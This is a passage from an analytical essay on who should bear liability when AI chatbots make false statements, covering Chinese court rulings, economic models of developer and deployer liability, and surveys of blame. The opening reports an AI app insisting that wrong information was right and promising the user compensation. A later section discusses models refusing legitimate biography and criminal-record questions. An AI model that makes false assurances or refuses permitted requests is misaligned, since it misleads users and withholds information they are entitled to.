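The Hangzhou Internet Court ruled against a user who sued for 9,999 yuan in what Chinese media called the country's first case about an AI hallucination. The user, surnamed Liang, had asked an AI app about a university in June 2025 and received wrong information about a campus. When he corrected it, the app generated replies saying that the information was right, that he would be paid 100,000 yuan if it was wrong, and that he should sue in Hangzhou.

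The court held that the promise didn't bind the company, because an AI isn't a legal person and can't express an intention, and nothing suggested that the company had meant to be bound by such messages. The case differs from *Moffatt* because a customer can reasonably believe what an airline's chatbot says about a refund, but shouldn't rely on a chatbot's promise of 100,000 yuan made during an argument.

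The court then rejected strict liability. It treated the app as a service, not a product, so Liang had to prove that the company was at fault. Companies offering such services do have a strict duty to keep out content that the law prohibits. For ordinary inaccuracies, the court required a clear warning about the technology's limits and reasonable measures to improve accuracy. The company had displayed warnings in several places and used document retrieval to make answers more reliable. Liang also hadn't proved that the answer caused any loss.

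The Hangzhou decision fits the final wording of China's Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, in force since August 2023. They make a service provider responsible as the producer of the content, which, read strictly, would make the company answer for a false sentence as if an employee had written it. However, an April 2023 draft had required generated content to be true and accurate, while the final version only requires effective measures to improve accuracy and reliability. The decision suggests that being the "producer" identifies who has the duties without making every error a breach of them.

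The man might do better than Liang because the same measures forbid generated content that infringes a person's reputation. A court could treat a false claim of a conviction more like prohibited content than like a mistake about a campus, and a warning that answers may be wrong would then be a weaker defence. A provider that discovers illegal content has to stop generating it, remove it and take steps such as retraining the model. Like the German courts, these rules put a person who complains in a better position than one who doesn't.

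The company in Liang's case both developed and operated the app. The measures define a provider as anyone who uses generative AI to offer a service to the public in mainland China, including through an API, so when the roles are separate, C clearly qualifies. A also qualifies if it offers public access to its model through an API, but probably not if it only publishes the weights. B is in the same position as A, so a fine-tuner that hands C a finished model may have no duties under these rules, just as it probably has none under the EU's AI Act.

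The same court has dealt with a fine-tuned model in a copyright case. Users of a Chinese platform had adapted an image model to draw Ultraman, a Japanese superhero, and shared their versions there. In 2024 the court held the platform liable for assisting the infringement, because it should have known what the users were doing and hadn't taken the necessary measures. A famous character is easy to recognise in a model's name or sample pictures, but nothing similar would show that B's version generated fraud accusations against an unknown man, so a platform that offered it would probably have to act only after he complained.

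## Economic arguments about who should bear the cost

Most of the European and Canadian rulings hold the firm that runs the chatbot responsible for the chatbot's statements, mainly because that firm chose to offer the service. Economists instead ask which rule would lead firms to prevent false accusations at the lowest total cost, counting both the money spent on prevention and the harm that still happens. The best rule may therefore leave some false accusations in place, because stopping the last few would cost more than the harm they do.

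### The least-cost avoider

The American legal scholar Guido Calabresi argued in 1970 that the law should put the cost of an accident on the "least-cost avoider", whoever could have avoided it most cheaply. Hacker and Holweg use this idea to justify duties on base model developers. Usually one firm develops each model and a thousand may build on it, so fixing a problem in the base model saves the others from each having to fix it themselves. *Regulating AI Agents* takes the same view of some risks, such as a model reproducing sensitive training data, which the developer can prevent more reliably than overlapping safeguards can.

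*Delegation Rights* (2026), an economic paper about AI agents that act for people on websites, divides responsibility by type of failure. The agent's provider would answer for missing logs, for example, and the account holder for fraudulent instructions. Dividing responsibility suits false accusations better than choosing one firm, because each firm can take different precautions. A can train its model to admit ignorance, B can stop its fine-tuning earlier, and C can block questions about people's criminal records. If the law holds only one of them responsible, it loses the cheap precautions of the other two.

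The economist Steven Shavell analysed accidents of this kind in a 1987 book. If only one party can prevent the harm, making it pay for all the harm gives it the right incentive. If several can, any party that isn't liable will invest too little in prevention. Splitting liability among them doesn't fully solve this, because each party pays for all of its own precautions but gets only part of the benefit.

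### A worked example with A and C

If we leave B out for now, C runs A's model directly. In this example, which uses invented figures, a harmful false accusation costs the victim €50,000. A can spend €2,000 a year training the model to say less about people it has little data on, and C can spend €1,000 a year filtering questions about criminal records.

| Who takes care | Cost of care | Chance of an accusation per year | Expected loss | Total |
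|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | €0 | 20% | €10,000 | €10,000 |
| A only | €2,000 | 10% | €5,000 | €7,000 |
| C only | €1,000 | 8% | €4,000 | €5,000 |
| Both | €3,000 | 2% | €1,000 | €4,000 |

C is the least-cost avoider if only one firm acts, but the cheapest outcome overall requires both.

If A alone is liable, it trains the model, because that cuts its yearly cost from €10,000 to €7,000. C isn't liable, so it doesn't buy the filter. If C alone is liable, it installs the filter, A does nothing, and the total cost is €5,000, which is lower but still €1,000 above the minimum.

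Under joint liability, the outcome depends on how the firms split the loss once one of them has paid the victim. Suppose each ends up with half the loss regardless of what it did. Once C has its filter, A's training would reduce the expected loss by another €3,000. A would save only half of that, €1,500, so it won't spend €2,000 on the training, and the total stays at €5,000.

Now suppose that a careless firm must fully reimburse a careful one, and that they split the loss only if both were careful or both were careless. If C has its filter and A doesn't train the model, A bears the whole expected loss of €4,000. If A does train it, A pays €2,000 for the training and €500 as its half of the remaining loss. A therefore trains the model, C keeps its filter for similar reasons, and the total cost falls to €4,000. This works only if a court can find out what each firm did, which is why records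 matter.

The firms could also reach the cheapest outcome by contract. If C alone is liable, A's training is worth €3,000 to C and costs A €2,000, so C could pay A to do it. Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?*, think that developers and deployers can settle their shares this way, and give the example of Microsoft building Bing on OpenAI's model. This is reasonable for two large companies with a contract, but if C downloaded A's weights without ever contacting A, C has nobody to bargain with.

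The case for upstream liability gets stronger as more deployers use a model, provided they face the same fault. If ten deployers like C use it, A's €2,000 of training protects all of them. Even with equal shares, A would save €1,500 on each deployer, or €15,000 in all, well above the cost of the training.

### When C cannot pay

Suppose C has only €5,000, so an accusation can't cost it more than that. The filter then reduces C's own expected payments from €1,000 to €400 a year, and C won't spend €1,000 to save €600. If C alone is liable, neither firm takes care and the victim recovers a tenth of his loss. Shavell called such defendants "judgment proof".

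| Who is liable | C can pay in full | C has only €5,000 |
|---|---|---|
| A alone | A takes care: €7,000 | A takes care: €7,000 |
| C alone | C takes care: €5,000 | Neither takes care: €10,000 |
| Both, in equal shares | C takes care: €5,000 | A takes care: €7,000 |
| Both, and a careless firm reimburses a careful one | Both take care: €4,000 | A takes care: €7,000 |

Joint liability still works fairly well here. A knows that it will pay €45,000 of any loss, so it trains the model, and the victim can recover everything. The drawback is that a careful A pays for a careless C. Nguyen and colleagues give a more extreme example, in which a victim who is 1% at fault suffers a $100,000 loss, a rich defendant is also 1% at fault, and a poor one is 98% at fault. The victim can collect $99,000 from the rich defendant under joint liability, but only $1,000 under proportionate liability, where each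 defendant pays only for its own share.

Compulsory insurance would protect the victim without putting the whole burden on A. *Delegation Rights* suggests that providers of high-risk agents might have to buy insurance or post a bond before they can operate. Insurance would restore C's incentive to install the filter only if doing so lowered its premium, so insurers would have to check that the filter was in place. A bond is simpler, but it excludes honest small firms that can't raise the money. Character.AI's bankruptcy suggests that larger companies can also be unable to pay.

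### Models of a developer and a specialist

*Fine-Tuning Games* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2023) analyses how a general developer and a specialist divide the work of building a product. The two firms first agree how to share the revenue. The developer then invests in the model's performance, and the specialist decides how much to add. Each firm's payoff is its share of the revenue minus its own costs, and each knows the other's costs.

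They found that the firms often share revenue even when one has much higher costs. In one version, revenue equals performance and costs rise with the square of the improvement. If the specialist can improve the model at half the developer's cost, a developer that could dictate the terms would keep only two thirds of the revenue, because taking everything would leave the specialist no reason to do its cheaper work.

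With many specialists, each one contributes, free-rides by selling the AI model unimproved, or abstains. A specialist free-rides when selling the AI model as it stands is profitable but improving it isn't. In the worked example, C would free-ride if it sold A's model without the filter. But the economic model includes neither liability nor a measure of safety, so in it free-riding harms the public only by reducing performance somewhat.

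Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025), in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, added a regulator who can set a minimum level of safety for either firm or both. In their version with safety alone, suppose revenue equals the final level of safety and each firm's cost is the square of the safety it adds. If the firms split revenue equally, each adds 0.25, safety reaches 0.5, and each earns a profit of 0.1875.

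Now the regulator requires the specialist's finished product to reach a safety level of 0.49, slightly below the 0.5 it reaches without the rule. The developer stops investing, because the specialist will have to reach 0.49 by itself or leave the market. Reaching 0.49 costs the specialist 0.2401, and its half of the revenue is 0.245, so it stays in with almost no profit. The developer's profit rises to 0.245, and safety falls to 0.49. Without the rule, the developer wouldn't have gained by stopping, because the specialist would have added only 0.25.

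The fall is tiny in this example, but they prove that some weak minimum on the specialist alone backfires whenever the firms share revenue and have costs of this form. The effect is larger when the developer takes more of the revenue. A minimum at or above the unregulated level can't backfire.

Setting minimums for both firms can work much better. If the developer must reach 0.5 and the specialist 1, safety doubles and each firm earns 0.25, more than either earned without regulation. Without the rule, a promise wouldn't be enough to reach this outcome, because once the developer had invested, the specialist would gain by doing less than it had agreed. The researchers also solved 49,686 games that included both performance and safety, and again found that regulation backfired in some and benefited both firms in others.

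It is less clear how far this applies to false accusations. The model assumes that safer products bring in more revenue, but the man accused of fraud isn't a customer. If customers don't pay for his protection, unregulated firms will invest little in it, so a weak rule can't reduce that investment much. The model also assumes that the regulator can measure safety and that the firms bargain over revenue, which describes a developer with paying API customers better than one that releases its weights publicly. The warning still seems fair for rules that bind only C, because A could respond by leaving the safety work to C.

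### Duties on developers or on modifiers

Williams and colleagues compare two ways to regulate harmful changes to a model. One is for governments to make the original developer guard against them, for example by testing how others might modify the model, vetting customers, monitoring fine-tuning through its API, or blocking very large modifications. This would keep the number of regulated firms small and build on what several developers already do.

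Their objections to this approach are serious. A regulator couldn't act directly against the firm that made the harmful change. A developer could set up a subsidiary to do training that the developer isn't allowed to do itself. As a precaution, developers might also ban useful modifications or keep customers' chat logs for long periods. Many of these measures are impractical once the weights are public.

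The alternative is to regulate the modifiers. A regulator could then stop B, and a duty to register would help the man find B. But there are many thousands of modifiers, from hobbyists to multinationals, and compliance costs would weigh most on the smallest. Some would leave the market, and others would ignore the rules because they thought nobody would check. Many also couldn't test the model properly without information from its developer.

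Williams and colleagues recommend that governments act in stages. Governments would start by issuing voluntary guidance and requiring regulated developers to consider likely modifications in their risk assessments. They would put duties on modifiers only if modified models still caused enough harm. The duties would apply only to those who modified an already regulated model and either knowingly altered its safeguards or had other reason to expect unacceptable risk. These modifiers would have to register and show that their versions were safe enough.

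This is a sensible plan for the dangers they mainly discuss, such as help with weapons, but it would probably never apply to B, who did not knowingly alter any safeguard and had no reason to think that a news archive was dangerous. They also found verifiable cases of harm by modifiers "surprisingly scarce", perhaps because harm is so hard to trace to a modification, so a plan that depends on such cases could take a long time to have any effect. Liability after the event has an advantage for harm like the man's, because nobody needs to predict the harm, though Williams and colleagues warn that victims often lack the evidence to prove carelessness.

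### Shared testing

Hacker and Holweg propose dividing the compliance work, an approach they call federated compliance. The developer of the base model would test it under general conditions with standard benchmarks and publish the results and known risks. Whoever adapts the model would test the new version in its intended setting, with measures chosen for that setting. A public database would list models and modifications, and the duties would grow with the extent of the change and the likely harm. Small firms would get simpler compliance options but remain fully liable.

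Both firms would have duties, which matches the better result in Laufer and colleagues' model. The scheme also assigns each test to the firm that knows enough to run it. B could add a few hundred questions about private people in its archive at little expense, while A couldn't guess that they were needed.

The weak point is that A benefits when the standard tests find nothing, because Hacker and Holweg would then usually put the fault on the firm that customised A's model. Someone other than A should therefore have a say in those tests.

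*Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) proposes a register of who controls each layer of an AI system, from the computing hardware to the logs, so that the firm controlling a layer is responsible for its failures. The man would learn about B from the register. It would be less useful for dividing the cost between A and B, because the accusation against him may have required both A's tendency to invent and B's archive.

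### Apportioning by intent

In *Where Intention Goes, Responsibility Flows*, a perspective article in the journal *PNAS* dated 30 October 2026, the communication researcher Martin Hilbert argues that every output reflects layers of human intention. Some people choose what the model optimises for and what data it is trained on, and others choose where to deploy it and what to ask. In his view, courts should ask which choices each party made, whether those choices foreseeably caused the harm, and what share of the responsibility follows. The more specifically a party intended the output, the larger its share should be.

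He compares a language model to a die with an enormous number of sides. The maker of a die with the same number on every face intends the result. The maker of an ordinary die intends only the range of results, and so is responsible for the risks it knew about or should have known about. On this view, a developer can't avoid responsibility by arguing that nobody chose the words, but its share of responsibility falls if someone else removes the safeguards it built.

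Hilbert accepts that a victim can rarely prove each firm's contribution. He suggests following Superfund, the American law on cleaning up toxic waste sites, by holding each contributing party liable for its share unless it proves otherwise. Where the harm can't be divided, he would apply joint and several liability. He would also have courts presume a system defective when it causes a foreseeable kind of harm, unless the company shows that it took adequate care and had no safer alternative design.

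Shifting the burden of proof is the best part of the proposal. A has the original model, B has the archive, and C may have the logs, so they can compare the models far more cheaply than the man can. Firms would also have a reason to keep old versions. Superfund is a discouraging precedent in another respect, though, because polluters have spent years and large sums suing each other over their shares. That law lets minor contributors settle early for small amounts, and an AI version would need a similar provision for hobbyists.

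Intent is a less useful guide. It works when a propaganda network trains a model to lie, and the network's operators should then bear nearly all the cost. In the A-B-C case nobody intended the accusation, so the division depends on foreseeability, and two judges could reasonably assign B 60% or 30%. Knowing what each party intended also doesn't help much in finding who could have prevented the harm cheaply. C had no intention concerning the man, yet its filter may have been the cheapest precaution.

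Hilbert also mentions funds that pay victims without deciding who was at fault. An excise tax on each dose funds the American vaccine programme, which makes about 60% of its awards through settlements in which the government doesn't find that the vaccine caused the injury. A levy on AI services could pay the man even if B had vanished. But unless the rate depended on each firm's record, careful firms would pay the same levy as careless ones.

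### Over-cautious models and open release

Heavy liability can also make firms too careful. Suppose a chatbot gets one in a thousand answers about people's criminal records wrong, and one in a hundred of those wrong answers causes a €50,000 loss. The expected liability is 50 cents per answer, probably far more than C earns from it. C would then block all such questions, even those with true and important answers, such as whether a candidate for office has a fraud conviction. The public would lose those answers, but C wouldn't bear the loss. Fine-tuning can have the same side effect, as in the experiment where the model trained only on familiar facts refused many requests for biographies.

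This is a good reason to require fault, or to protect statements about public figures more strongly, as American law does. It is a weaker reason to excuse firms for false statements about private individuals, since few people need a general chatbot to tell them about a stranger's criminal record. C could also still quote a reliable source if it were liable for invented convictions.

Open release raises a similar problem, because A would probably stop publishing its weights if it had to pay for whatever thousands of strangers did with them. Researchers would lose models they can inspect, small firms would depend on a few API providers, and victims would lose the unmodified copies that help show who caused a falsehood. Hilbert thinks adequate warnings could shift responsibility from an open model's developer to those who deploy and use it, without stifling open-source work. That seems right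 for what strangers add, but it shouldn't cover faults already in A's weights, because A could have tested for those before release and a warning to C doesn't protect the man.

### Whom people blame

Surveys give some idea of what juries might do, though they can't settle who ought to pay. Nguyen and colleagues gave 199 American participants short stories about unintended harm involving generative AI, such as a leaked manuscript and a weight-loss plan. Participants divided the blame among the victim, the company deploying the AI, the AI's user and the AI itself, and 36% assigned some to the AI. They then divided the blame again after being told that an AI can't legally be at fault.

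Some of the AI's share of the blame went to the victim or the user instead of the company in between 27% and 73% of the cases in which participants had blamed the AI, depending on the calculation. Participants who then learned about rules such as joint liability rarely changed their figures enough to cross a threshold that would change who paid. The researchers therefore propose joint and several liability for anyone who deploys or uses generative AI without reasonable care, so that victims lose less money when blame is misplaced. Their participants read short texts alone and didn't deliberate as a jury would, and none of the four stories was about defamation.

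In experiments reported in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026), participants rated the human user as less responsible when the scenario included a developer, while their ratings of the AI hardly changed. They judged a developer that had ignored safety tests for profit about as harshly as one that had never run them, though a court would usually treat knowingly ignoring a danger as worse.

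The wording of news reports about AI seems to affect whom people blame less than critics fear. *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (Hou, Hao and colleagues, 2026) analysed 815 responses from Americans who ranked who was responsible for harms such as a restaurant chatbot giving the wrong opening hours, and found that describing AI in human terms made little or no difference to their views. In *The Siren Song of LLMs* (2025), a small study of manipulative chatbot behaviour, 13 participants blamed the model in one scenario, 11 blamed the company and 2 blamed the user.

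Hou and colleagues offered "the developer or deployer" as a single choice, and Nguyen and colleagues also treated them as one party. Neither study measures how people would divide blame between developers and deployers, and neither included fine-tuners. A 2026 Colorado law will soon require courts to allocate fault between developers and deployers according to their relative fault, in discrimination cases where an automated system materially influenced an important decision.
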